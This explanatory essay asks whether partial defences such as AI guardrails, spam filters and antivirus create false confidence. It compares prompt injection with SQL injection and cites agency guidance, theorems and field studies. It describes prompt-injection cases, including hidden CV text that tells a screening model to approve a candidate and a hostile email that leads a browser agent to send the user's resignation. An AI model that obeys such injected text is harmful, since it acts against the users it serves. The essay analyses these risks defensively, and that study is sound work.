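# Do partial defences against endlessly variable attacks create false confidence?

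## What are a partial mitigation and an unbounded attack class?

In computer security, a partial mitigation is a defence that makes attacks succeed less often or do less harm, without removing the weakness they exploit. Examples include spam filters, antivirus software and, more recently, the filters that companies place around AI models, often called guardrails. Many such defences face an unbounded attack class, a family of attacks with no practical limit on new variants, so a defender who blocks every known attack will still face new ones.

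A parameterised query sends a database its command and its data separately, so a programmer who uses one stops an attack called SQL injection whatever a visitor types. This closes a vulnerability, which means changing the system so that a whole class of attack fails on any input. A company that screens the text going into an AI model for hostile phrases stops those phrases, but an attacker who rewords them gets through. Screening lowers the rate at which attacks succeed. That may be well worth doing, but a manager or regulator who mistakes it for closing a vulnerability may trust the system with more than it can protect.

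### A weakness with a repair

Programs send commands to most business databases in a language called SQL. Suppose a bank's website looks up a balance by asking for a visitor's name, inserting the typed text directly into an SQL command, and sending that command to the database. If a visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command.

A simple fix is for the programmer to write the command first, with a gap for the name, and supply the name afterwards. According to the *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software security foundation, the database will then always distinguish code from data. If a visitor types SQL into the name field, the database just searches for a customer with that text as their name, so nobody has to predict what attackers will try. Table names, column names and the sort order can't be supplied this way, and for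 those OWASP recommends choosing from a fixed list of permitted values or redesigning the query.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

A large language model is software trained on a great deal of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Developers give it instructions in ordinary language, followed by the material it should work on. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the standard example of what can go wrong. A recruiter's system tells a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements, then feeds in each candidate's CV. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to approve the CV for interview. If the model follows that text, the candidate's data has worked as an instruction, even though the candidate never had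 access to the recruiter's system.

Prompt injection is text from a third party that an AI system reads as data but follows as an instruction. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* mentions attackers who uncovered the hidden instructions of Microsoft's New Bing search engine and others who stole secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant. The risk is greater with AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a company's files. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from national cyber agencies, points out that an agent inherits the weaknesses of its underlying language model. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports a talk by Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, who said that a successful injection used to produce a bad answer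 but can now trigger a chain of real actions.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who finds an input that gets the model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. The terms are not used consistently. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls the CV case "indirect" prompt injection and also recognises a "direct" kind, in which the user's own text overrides the developer's instructions. NIST notes that the user is often the victim of the indirect kind. Who the attacker is matters for defence because a company can limit the harm of an injected instruction by giving the model less power to act, but in many jailbreaks the forbidden answer is itself the harm, and taking away the model's tools does not prevent it.

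### The NCSC's argument

David C observes that many security professionals with web application experience assume prompt injection is conceptually similar to SQL injection, a comparison he considers dangerous. He explains that a database engine executes instructions, whereas it stores data or uses it in queries. Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by enforcing this existing distinction.

A language model has no such difference to enforce, because it receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can try to detect injection attempts, train the model to give priority to its instructions, or mark which passages are data. On David C's account, all of these methods impose the idea of "instruction" and "data" on a technology that does not itself distinguish them. Blocking known bad phrases works least well, since an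 attacker has endless ways to rephrase.

He therefore prefers to think of the model as a confused deputy, the security term for a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so he advises developers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks. Where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool. He also advises buyers to beware of any product said to "stop" prompt injection and to look for suppliers who understand how their product reduces it.

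The missing boundary explains why no parameterised query for prompts exists today, but it does not show that training could never produce a boundary reliable enough for most purposes. David C mostly hedges his claim, writing that there is "a good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was. In one place he says flatly that the risk can't be mitigated, which goes further than his reasoning supports.

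NIST had described the flaw some months earlier as similar to the one behind SQL injection, because in both cases data and instructions arrive through the same channel. The two agencies disagree less than it seems, because NIST was describing the cause, while the NCSC's warning is about the fix that a security professional may expect on hearing the word "similar".

### Why "current" models

The post refers only to current language models. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) later tried to turn the intuition into a theorem, and in the process identified the intuition's limits. They require that a model's consequential decisions, such as refusing a request or calling a tool, depend on what untrusted text means and never on how it is encoded. They show that no mechanism working only inside the model's shared processing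 can guarantee this.

Part of the proof concerns telling where a piece of text came from. Suppose an ideal observer sees one of the model's internal representations and must guess whether it came from the developer or from an outsider, each being equally likely. The smallest achievable error is

P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of representation lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the observer still errs once in a hundred guesses. The rest of the proof adds that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that produces the decisions, and that a finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour over an infinite number of encodings.

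Overlap is certain for single words as they enter the model, because "the" has the same representation whoever wrote it. Pant and colleagues assume it for the deeper layers, where the model has mixed in context. So the theorem rules out a guarantee but does not determine how rare failures could become. It also does not cover models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate pipelines, models whose structure prevents untrusted text from reaching control decisions, or systems in which software outside the model decides what the model may do.

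Such designs are still being researched. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says a mature design would let a model read untrusted content for information while preventing that content from changing its goals or permissions. The labels and delimiters now in use do not strictly enforce this separation. Even a clean separation might not be enough. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can still corrupt an agent's work, for instance through the values it passes to a tool, even when the agent has obeyed no foreign instruction. A CV could mislead an agent just by containing false claims.

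### How to measure a partial defence

Without a guarantee, a buyer has to rely on tests, and test results mean little unless the buyer knows what the tester did. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts, or of test scenarios, in which the attacker succeeds. If a filter lets through one attempt in a hundred, and attempts succeed or fail independently, an attacker who tries a hundred times has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. A report could truthfully give the same filter's success rate as 1 per cent per attempt or 63 per cent per scenario of a hundred attempts.

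Test results also depend on whether the attacker adapts. A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, written before the defence or without regard to it. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack in response to how the defence behaves. This is closer to real conditions, since David C expects attackers to have to refine their attempts and recommends watching for the failed ones that reveal them. Static tests therefore tend to make a defence look stronger than it is, and Pant and colleagues remark that many published defences are broken within weeks. Any result is also limited by the attack budget, which is the attempts, time, money, skill and knowledge of the defence that the tester may use. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find.

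A filter can also produce false positives, which are harmless inputs that it blocks. When attacks are rare, false positives can outnumber the attacks it blocks. If one message in ten thousand is hostile and the filter wrongly blocks one harmless message in a thousand, then about ten of every eleven messages it blocks are harmless, even if it never misses an attack.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved a version of this trade-off, with a computer-checked proof, for defences that rewrite prompts before the model sees them. If such a defence leaves every harmless prompt unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, with no sudden jumps, it cannot make every output strictly safe. A series of harmless prompts can get closer and closer to the limit of what is acceptable, and because each one passes unchanged, the prompt exactly at the limit must pass unchanged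 too. Proving that prompts clearly over the limit also get through requires a further condition, that the danger rises steeply near the limit. The result does not cover safety training, checks on the model's output, or filters that simply block. But it does show that a rewriting defence of this kind must change some harmless prompts if it is to be complete.

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the defence in place. A low count of incidents is poor evidence that it is small. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP's 2026 ranking of threats to language model applications put prompt injection first, although it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also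 be low if few attackers had tried yet or if victims had not noticed. OWASP's advice to design the surrounding system on the assumption that somebody will eventually get past the model's boundary applies whichever explanation is true.

### Three claims inside "false confidence"

False confidence means trusting a protection more than the evidence supports and acting differently as a result. An accusation of false confidence can contain up to three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

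People may believe that the defence is stronger than it is. To show this, a researcher has to ask users or buyers how many attacks in a hundred they think get through, then compare their answers with the results of adaptive tests. An exaggerated advertisement proves little by itself, since buyers may discount it.

People may take more risk because they have a defence, a response known as risk compensation. Testing for this requires comparing what similar people do with and without the defence, such as how much access they give an AI agent to their email. A survey of beliefs is not enough. The extra risk is not always a mistake. A firm that knows its filter halves the attack rate may be right to give the agent slightly more access as a result. Risk compensation becomes a problem when the added risk exceeds the added protection.

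A partial defence may also lead people to postpone fixing the underlying flaw. Testing this would mean comparing how soon organisations with a partial defence fixed the flaw with how soon comparable organisations without one did. David C places the peak of SQL injection attacks around 2010, by which time few websites had dealt with the risk, and credits a decade of compromises with bringing better habits. The Record lists Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims. This history shows that repairs were delayed, but not that partial defences were the cause, because ignorance and cost would have produced the same delay.

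Current models have no complete repair for prompt injection, so a company would be postponing a redesign instead. It might keep the filter and never add a deterministic safeguard, which is a rule that ordinary software enforces without relying on a model's judgement, such as one that denies the agent a permission. Or it might put off deciding that the job is unsuitable for a language model.

A weak defence does not by itself create false confidence. OWASP's guidance on SQL injection also covers escaping, in which the programmer alters special characters in the visitor's input before putting it in a query. It calls the method frail, strongly discourages it and says it cannot guarantee to prevent every injection, so nobody who reads the guidance will be misled about how weak escaping is. Suppose, similarly, that two recruiters use a model to screen CVs and a filter to catch instructions hidden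 in them. The first recruiter's supplier admits that its filter misses one hidden instruction in five, so the recruiter has a person read every CV the model recommends. The second recruiter's filter misses only one in a thousand, but it was sold as a product that "stops" prompt injection, and the recruiter has dismissed the person who read the CVs. Any false confidence here is the second recruiter's, even though the second filter is much better.

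## Why did spam filtering work without ever stopping spam?

Most people with an email account rely on a partial mitigation, the spam filter, which keeps nearly all junk mail out of sight but doesn't stop spammers from sending it. That has been good enough partly because of how the filters work and how spammers make money.

### How a filter scores a message

Graham (2002), a programmer, describes in *A Plan for Spam* how he spent six months writing rules by hand to catch junk mail. Simple rules did well at first. One that looked for the word "click" caught 79.7 per cent of his spam, with 1.2 per cent false positives. The last few per cent were much harder to catch, and stricter rules blocked more legitimate mail. He then switched to a statistical filter, which calculates from past mail how strongly each word suggests spam.

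Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. For each word, the filter divides the number of appearances in spam by the number of spam messages, and does the same for legitimate mail. The word's score is its spam rate divided by the sum of the two rates. Graham doubled the legitimate counts because he thought losing a real message was far worse than seeing a junk one. A word that appeared 40 times in the spam and 5 times in the legitimate mail would score 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0025) = 0.8. He kept all scores between 0.01 and 0.99.

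When a message arrives, the filter takes the fifteen words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P = p₁p₂…pₙ / (p₁p₂…pₙ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ))

In Graham's mail "sex" scored 0.97 and "sexy" scored 0.99. With no other evidence, a message containing both gets

(0.97 × 0.99) / (0.97 × 0.99 + 0.03 × 0.01) = 0.9997,

or a 99.97 per cent probability of being spam. Innocent words pull the other way. "Describe" had never appeared in his spam and scored 0.01, so a message whose only evidence was "sex" and "describe" would get about 0.25, far below the 0.9 at which his filter treated a message as spam.

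Graham reported that his filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no legitimate ones. But he tested it only on his own mail, and the test was in effect static, because the spam had not been written to evade his filter. He recognised this limit and asked how well spammers could do if they knew exactly how the filter worked.

Part of his answer was to keep retraining the filter. Each user would have a second delete button, for spam, and every press would give the filter another example. If spammers disguised a word, the filter would soon count the disguised version against them even more heavily than the original. *Some Plan(s) for Spam*, a post on the programming blog Coding Horror, reports that one user's filter reached 95 per cent accuracy within a day and nearly 99 per cent after two months.

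Graham also argued that disguising spam reduces sales, because a message that gets past the filter has to look like the recipient's ordinary mail, which leaves little room for a sales pitch. He put the cost of sending a million messages at about $200 and the number of responses at 15 per million at best, so each response cost at least $13. Blocking 95 per cent of messages would multiply that by 20, to about $267, and he thought few spammers had the margins to absorb the increase. He predicted that they would eventually stop sending spam.

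### What one campaign earned

Six years later, spammers were sending an estimated 120 billion messages a day. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes a way to measure what some of those messages earned. The researchers infiltrated Storm, a network of infected computers that criminals used to send spam. Some of these computers relayed the operators' orders to the ones that sent the messages. The researchers ran eight of these relays and changed the links in the spam passing through, which Storm would have sent anyway. Anyone who clicked reached a copy of the advertised pharmacy's website that the researchers controlled. The copy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error page at checkout, so it never collected card details.

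Over 26 days, the relays handed out 347,590,389 pharmacy messages for sending. Mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million, but many of those went to junk folders. In the researchers' own test accounts, Hotmail let none of the pharmacy messages into the inbox and Gmail let in about 7 in 100,000. Excluding automated visitors, the site received 10,522 visits, and 28 people tried to buy something, or one for every 12.4 million messages. Their orders would have totalled $2,731.88, or $7.86 per million messages sent.

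At the time, hiring somebody to send a million messages cost just under $80, so a spammer paying that price would have lost a lot of money. Kanich and colleagues suspected that Storm's operators were selling the drugs themselves and sending the messages at cost, though the researchers could not estimate that cost.

Suppose every recipient now gets an additional filter that stops 99 per cent of the messages that had been getting through, and sales fall in proportion. Revenue drops from $7.86 per million messages to about 8 cents. Whether the spammer gives up depends on the cost of sending:

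| Cost per million messages | Profit before the filter | Profit after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| $80 (roughly the 2008 retail price) | −$72.14 | −$79.92 |
| $1 (assumed) | $6.86 | −$0.92 |
| $0.05 (assumed) | $7.81 | $0.03 |

These figures overstate the spammer's profit because they subtract only the cost of sending from revenue, and a pharmacy would probably have kept about half of that revenue. The "before" case also includes some filtering, because the campaign already faced filters.

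The calculation supports Graham's reasoning, but it also suggests why his prediction failed. A spammer who can send cheaply enough can stay in business despite a very good filter, and not everyone has one. If only nine recipients in ten had the additional filter, revenue would fall to about 86 cents per million, eleven times what it would be if everybody had it. Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective protection. They also observed that filtering had pushed spammers into sending more messages, the opposite of what Graham hoped for. People with good filters were still spared nearly all of the spam.

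Twenty-eight sales are a small sample, and the researchers warned strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. They speculated, however, that spammers' profit margins were thin enough for new defences to hurt their business.

### Why weak defences often suffice

Economists of security have generalised the point beyond spam. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, starts from the condition that a criminal who wants money must on average gain more than he spends:

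E(G) − C > 0,

where E(G) is the average gain across all attacks, including the failures, and C is the average cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning stolen access into cash. If attacks cost nothing, the condition rules out nothing and defenders have to block everything. Herley argues that the cost is never quite zero, since otherwise spam would swamp all other traffic.

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) uses this condition to explain why so many people with poor security come to no harm. The common security saying that a system is only as strong as its weakest link is true when one attacker faces one victim. An attacker who targets millions of people can't look for each person's weakest link, and has to choose a single method that is profitable across the whole group. Careful people lower the average return, and if they lower it enough, nobody uses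 the method and the careless escape too.

Their best example is the person who uses a dog's name as a bank password. Suppose 1 per cent of customers do this, and an automated search can find the dog's name for 1 per cent of people and the bank username for 1 per cent. An attacker then gets into one account per million people tried. If the account holds $100 and a hundred attackers try this, each can expect about a dollar for researching a million people, so the attack would lose money even though the password is terrible.

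Florêncio and Herley chose these percentages for illustration and did not measure what attackers spend. Their model fits the fact that most people neglect security, yet fewer than 5 per cent have an account hijacked in a year, by the estimates they cite. Part of this must also be due to banks catching or reversing fraudulent transfers, which the model allows for. The model leaves out attackers who want revenge, fame or secrets, and who may find an attack worthwhile even if they lose money on it.

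### When one success pays for many attempts

The argument doesn't hold for targeted phishing, in which a fraudster researches a particular person and writes a message tailored to them. Florêncio and Herley accept that an attacker who is after one person will look for that person's weakest defence, so the target can't safely neglect any.

Suppose a fraudster spends $50 on each attempt to deceive a company's finance clerk, and one attempt in ten produces a transfer of $100,000. The average gain is $10,000 per attempt. A filter that blocks 99 per cent of these messages cuts the average gain to $100, still leaving a $50 profit. The same filter would have ruined the spammer whose costs were $1 per million messages. The 99 per cent figure is generous here, because a message written for one clerk can look much like the clerk's ordinary mail, and a message sent only once gives the filter no earlier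 copies to learn from.

Mass attackers have not been able to copy this method because research takes labour. Roitzsch (2010), in *Plight of the Targeted Attacker*, a set of slides on an earlier paper by Herley, reports that personalising a mass attack might raise its yield 4.5 times, but is only profitable if it adds less than $0.00002 to the cost of each message, which is less than any human writer would charge. Herley's paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, concludes that targeted attackers need victims whose wealth is visible and far above average, and so ignore nearly everybody else. Software that could research and write personal messages for almost nothing would weaken the protection this gives most people.

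### What spam filters had in their favour

Four conditions helped spam filters succeed. A miss usually does little harm, because the user can delete the message in about a second. Attackers make huge numbers of attempts that are each worth almost nothing, so a lower success rate can wipe out the profit. Users recognise spam on sight and report it with a click, which gives the filter new examples within hours. Finally, a person reads whatever gets through. Nearly all the people who visited the copied pharmacy left without trying to buy anything, even though they were the most interested recipients.

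The conditions about losses and feedback have some theoretical support. Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues modelled a defender who only reacts to past attacks, and found that this defender can do as well as one with the best strategy fixed in advance. Their result assumes that no single attack is catastrophic and that the defender can see what the attacker did.

### Is prompt injection like a scam?

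OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) compared prompt injection to "scams and social engineering on the web", which work by deceiving people, and said that it was likewise unlikely ever to be fully solved. The post is about a browser whose agent can read pages, click and type on a user's behalf. Google's security staff took a similar view the following spring, when Gavish (2026) wrote in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a problem one solves and moves on from. The comparison is reasonable as a forecast, but it is less reassuring about how much harm a partial defence will leave, and the four conditions give mixed results on that question.

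A missed attack can cause a large loss. OpenAI lists forwarding a sensitive email, sending money and deleting files among the possible results. In its demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent read a hostile email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI advises keeping the agent logged out of accounts when the task allows. A missed attack can do much less harm if the agent is logged out and only reads public pages, which makes that case closer to spam.

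Most prompt injection attempts so far seem to be of low value. SecurityWeek reports that Google searched an archive of public web pages for known injection patterns, using a model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Most of what Google found came from individual site owners who seemed to be experimenting or playing pranks, according to the passage quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Malicious cases rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor the security company Forcepoint found sophisticated coordinated campaigns, although Forcepoint saw signs of shared tools. A search for known patterns on public pages would miss new patterns and anything sent by email.

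There is also no reason to expect attempts to stay low in value. An agent with access to a company's payments is worth a targeted attacker's time. Disguise may also weaken this attack less than it weakened spam, which needed an exciting pitch to make a sale. An injected instruction only has to work on the model, and a dull version may work just as well. It may still have to sound plausible. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering.

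A user who never sees a hidden instruction can't report it, so OpenAI gets quick feedback another way, by training a model to attack its own agent. The model tries an injection in a simulator, receives a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the attack. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that succeed, and says it can also include techniques seen in real use. Outsiders don't get the agent's reasoning, which gives OpenAI an advantage that Graham never had over spammers. But the agent learns mostly from attacks that OpenAI's model discovers, whereas a spam filter learns from what criminals actually send. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in Nolan's *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), doubts that such testing changes the underlying problem, and wants clearer limits on what these systems may do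 and whose instructions they follow.

Of these conditions, the human reader is the one that agents change most, since an agent reads things so that the user doesn't have to. OpenAI brings the user back in later by having the agent ask for confirmation before certain actions, such as completing a purchase or sending an email. The user then judges the proposed action without necessarily seeing the text that prompted it. This should stop an unwanted resignation if the user reads the request, but it may not reveal that a plausible-looking payment is going to the wrong account. The request is a deterministic safeguard only if ordinary software triggers it, since an injection might stop the model from asking.

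The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams. Scams exploit human weaknesses such as inattention and trust, and people can learn to resist them, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the model that only the developer can repair. On this view, the comparison shifts responsibility onto users, or at least suggests that it is acceptable for an agent to fall for tricks because people do.

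The objection is right about who can act, because no amount of training will help a user notice an instruction that only the agent reads. It is a little harsh on OpenAI's post, most of which describes the company's own work on the model and its safeguards, with advice to users at the end. Users would have to do a good deal to follow that advice, though. Among other things, they would have to avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to deal with their email however it sees fit, and such requests are much of what people would want an agent for. A technical flaw also may not have a complete fix. But if OpenAI wants to treat the agent like an employee who might be deceived, it can borrow what employers do. A shop that expects some of its clerks to be fooled trains them and also limits the refund any clerk can give without a manager.

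## What did antivirus software catch and miss?

Antivirus software has a harder job than a spam filter. It has to identify a malicious program before the program does any harm, and one miss can give an attacker control of the computer.

### How a scanner recognises malware

The traditional method uses signatures, which are distinctive patterns that analysts find in known malicious programs. Analysts send these patterns to customers, whose scanners check files for them. Heuristics are looser rules that flag files with features common in malware, so they can catch a program no analyst has seen. Behaviour monitoring checks running programs for suspicious actions, such as trying to alter other programs.

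Heuristic analysers and behaviour blockers leave more for the user to decide than scanners for known malware do. Bontchev (2007), in *The dark side of whitelisting*, points out that a heuristic analyser reports only that a file "may contain a virus", and a behaviour blocker reports that one program is trying to write to another, which may or may not be an attack. Bontchev, who worked for an antivirus company, considered scanners for known malware the weakest protection available, but thought people bought them because they give a plain yes or no.

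Signatures work well against a virus that copies itself from computer to computer, since one sample lets the analyst protect everybody the virus has not yet reached. A trojan, which poses as something harmless, usually doesn't copy itself. By the time an analyst receives a sample, the victim's computer is already compromised, and the attacker is unlikely to use the same trojan on anyone else. The criminals behind Storm, the spam network that Kanich and colleagues infiltrated, had a server that produced a new variant for every download, about 54,000 in one week. The software that generated the variants stayed on the server, so analysts could not study it to find what the variants had in common.

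A trojan written for a handful of people may never reach an analyst. *Targeted Trojan Horses Are the Future of Malware* (Schneier, 2006) reports that MessageLabs, an email security company, was removing about 3 million pieces of malware a day from email and classed only seven as targeted. The seven exclude any targeted malware that MessageLabs failed to recognise.

### Cohen's proof

Long before Storm, Fred Cohen had shown that no scanner could be perfect. He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. His argument, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1984), supposes that a perfect detector exists and derives a contradiction:

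1. Suppose a detector, D, examines any program and always returns the right answer, either "virus" or "not a virus".
2. Somebody could then write a program, C, that contains D and starts by running D on C itself.
3. The author makes C do the opposite of whatever D returns. If D returns "virus", C infects nothing. If D returns "not a virus", C infects other programs.
4. So if D returns "virus", C is not a virus, and D is wrong. If D returns "not a virus", C is a virus, and D is wrong again.
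5. D is therefore wrong about C in either case, which contradicts the assumption that it is always right.

A different detector might classify C correctly, but somebody could write another program around that detector. Cohen concluded that for any particular virus, some detector can catch it, and for any particular detector, some virus can get past it. The first claim needs qualifying, because 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) also lists the result that there are viruses no error-free detector can catch.

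Detecting viruses by their behaviour runs into the same problem as detecting them by their appearance, which Cohen had shown cannot be done perfectly. Under his definition, a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into a runnable program, counts as a virus if it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on the text it is given, so a detector would have to judge that text by its appearance.

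The proof rules out a detector with neither false alarms nor misses. A detector can still avoid all misses by flagging every program, but it would be useless. The proof also doesn't determine how often a scanner will miss the malware people actually meet, little of which is likely to contain a copy of the scanner. The theorem is consistent with a scanner that misses half of all malware and with one that misses a ten-thousandth. Cohen himself suggested accepting some false alarms and some misses in order to catch many viruses. Evans (2017) writes in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless". The theorem by Pant and colleagues about language models has the same limit.

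### Ranum's alternative

In *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005), the firewall designer Marcus Ranum attacked "enumerating badness", the practice of listing everything harmful and blocking it. A typical antivirus package listed more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his computer. He proposed listing those 30 and refusing to run anything else, so that the computer could block a new virus without anyone having to recognise it.

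Such a list is called an allowlist, or whitelist. It comes close to closing a vulnerability for unlisted programs, because it blocks them whatever they contain. Ranum expected managers to object that nobody could know every program on a large company's network. He replied that a chief technology officer without even a vague idea of what was running couldn't plan for capacity or disasters.

Bontchev's figures suggest the opposite. In 2007 Bit9, a company trying to list every legitimate program in existence, had listed 2.7 billion files and was aiming for 10 billion, while antivirus companies were dealing with about 5,000 new malicious programs a month. Both men could be right, because Ranum was counting the programs on one computer and Bontchev was counting those a supplier must list to serve all its customers. Keeping a list for one computer requires someone there who can judge each new program.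 Bontchev remarked that if users in general could do that, they would not get infected in the first place.

The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar point in *Is Antivirus Dead?*, a 2009 reply to Ranum. He expected most users to dismiss warnings about programs not on the approved list, and most IT departments to refuse the work of approving every change. He called antivirus "neither necessary nor sufficient for security", but kept using it because it was cheap and stopped a lot of malware.

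An allowlist also leaves gaps. A document can contain a small program, and a hostile document may exploit a flaw in a permitted program to take over that program. The CodeRed worm spread from one computer's memory to another's without ever existing as a file, so an allowlist had nothing to check. Bontchev traces these gaps to the design of ordinary computers, in which one program's code is another program's data. Conventional software can therefore have some of the same trouble separating instructions from data that language models have.

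He thought allowlists would suit only tightly controlled workplaces, and predicted that any company selling nothing else would fail. Allowlists did better where a manufacturer kept the list. *Schneier-Ranum Face-Off on Whitelisting and Blacklisting* (Schneier, 2011) gives the example of the iPhone, which ran only programs that Apple had approved. Users no longer had to judge each program, but they gave Apple control over what they could run. Schneier disliked this trade-off but observed that it did not seem to have hurt sales.

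### Fifty laptops in Montreal

*A Clinical Study of Risk Factors Related to Malware Infections* (Lalonde Lévesque, Nsiempba and colleagues, 2013) describes a four-month trial with 50 people recruited around a Montreal university. Each bought an identical laptop at a discount and used it as their own. All the laptops ran antivirus software from Trend Micro, which helped fund the research. The company also paid for the licences, according to *Evaluating Anti-Virus Products with Field Studies* (Lalonde-Lévesque, Davis and colleagues, 2012).

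The software detected 95 different threats on 19 laptops, so 38 per cent of the participants had encountered malware. One laptop accounted for 28 of the detections. The researchers examined each machine every month to find what the software had missed. They had recorded the state of the laptops beforehand, and they used diagnostic tools to list programs that started automatically, browser add-ons and changed files. They looked up anything unfamiliar in online databases and checked suspicious files with a service that runs many companies' scanners.

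This turned up 20 suspected infections. The researchers put the number of infected participants at ten, or 20 per cent. Months later they rescanned the 19 files they had captured, and Trend Micro's software still flagged none.

Most of the missed files were fairly mild. *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues, 2018) classifies 12 as unwanted software, seven as adware and one as a fake antivirus program that disabled other applications and demanded payment. The unwanted software and adware were toolbars and browser add-ons that changed home pages, redirected searches or showed advertisements. The 2013 paper had classified the same files differently and listed two as clean.

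The classification matters a great deal to the result. The researchers calculated the software's catch rate as

detected threats / (detected threats + missed threats).

Counting all 20 misses, the result is 95 / 115, or 83 per cent. The first two rows below are the researchers' figures, and the last applies the same formula to the fake antivirus alone.

| What counts as a miss | Misses | Participants infected | Catch rate |
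|---|---|---|---|
| All suspected infections | 20 | 20% | 83% |
| Adware and the fake antivirus | 8 | 12% | 92% |
| The fake antivirus only | 1 | 2% | 99% |

The last row overstates how well the software did, because the 95 detections included some adware. The researchers also warn that some detections may have been false positives and that their own checks may have missed infections.

### Why the laboratory results were better

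Two testing laboratories found that the software caught 98 and 99 per cent of threats over the same period. The researchers' own figure for people's homes was 83 or 92 per cent, so the software missed at least four times as large a share of threats there as in the laboratories.

This is partly because laboratories run automated tests without a user, whereas the Montreal participants had installed the toolbars themselves without realising it. Laboratories also choose their samples, and Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues complain that these collections are often too small or unrepresentative. If a collection contained only clear-cut malware, it would leave out the doubtful toolbars that made up most of the Montreal misses, and the two kinds of test would partly be measuring different things. Another weakness of the comparison is that the 2012 and 2013 papers name Trend Micro's premium product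 for home users, while the 2018 paper names a business product.

### No unprotected group

Every participant had antivirus software, so the trial could not show how many infections the software prevented. The 2013 paper infers that almost one in two new computers would have become infected within four months without it, and the 2018 paper lowers that figure to one in three. Both inferences assume that every blocked file would otherwise have caused an infection, but 17 of the 95 threats arrived on portable drives, where a file may sit unopened. They also assume that people would have behaved the same without protection. If the software made participants more careless, it blocked some threats they would otherwise have avoided.

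Data from the security company SurfRight allow a rough comparison. More than 100,000 people used its scanner over 55 days in 2009. Lalonde Lévesque and colleagues report that the scanner found infections on 32 per cent of computers with up-to-date antivirus software and 46 per cent of those without protection. That would be a reduction of about 30 per cent, much less than any catch rate in the table. But the researchers suspect that many people ran the scanner because they already thought something was wrong, and people who install antivirus software may differ in other ways from those who don't.

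### What the participants noticed

Participants' average rating of their protection was between 7.5 and 7.8 out of 10 each month. Those with a missed threat gave an average of 7.1 and those without an infection 7.8, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers asked about missed threats, eight people had noticed something strange and seven had not. Those seven had no sign that their antivirus software had failed, whereas people with a spam filter see each miss in their inbox.

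Seven of the nine participants who described themselves as computer experts encountered at least one threat, compared with 16 of the other 41. José Fernandez, who led the research, asked whether the experts had "a false sense of security" or were more curious and tolerant of risk (Polytechnique Montréal, 2013). They may also have used their computers more. With so few experts, the estimated effect is very uncertain, and any overconfidence may have been in their own skill rather than in the software.

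### Endpoint protection now

Many companies have since moved to endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on each computer and alerts security staff to suspicious behaviour. At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026), based on the cyber insurer's claims data, found that 60 per cent of the ransomware group Akira's victims had a leading EDR product.

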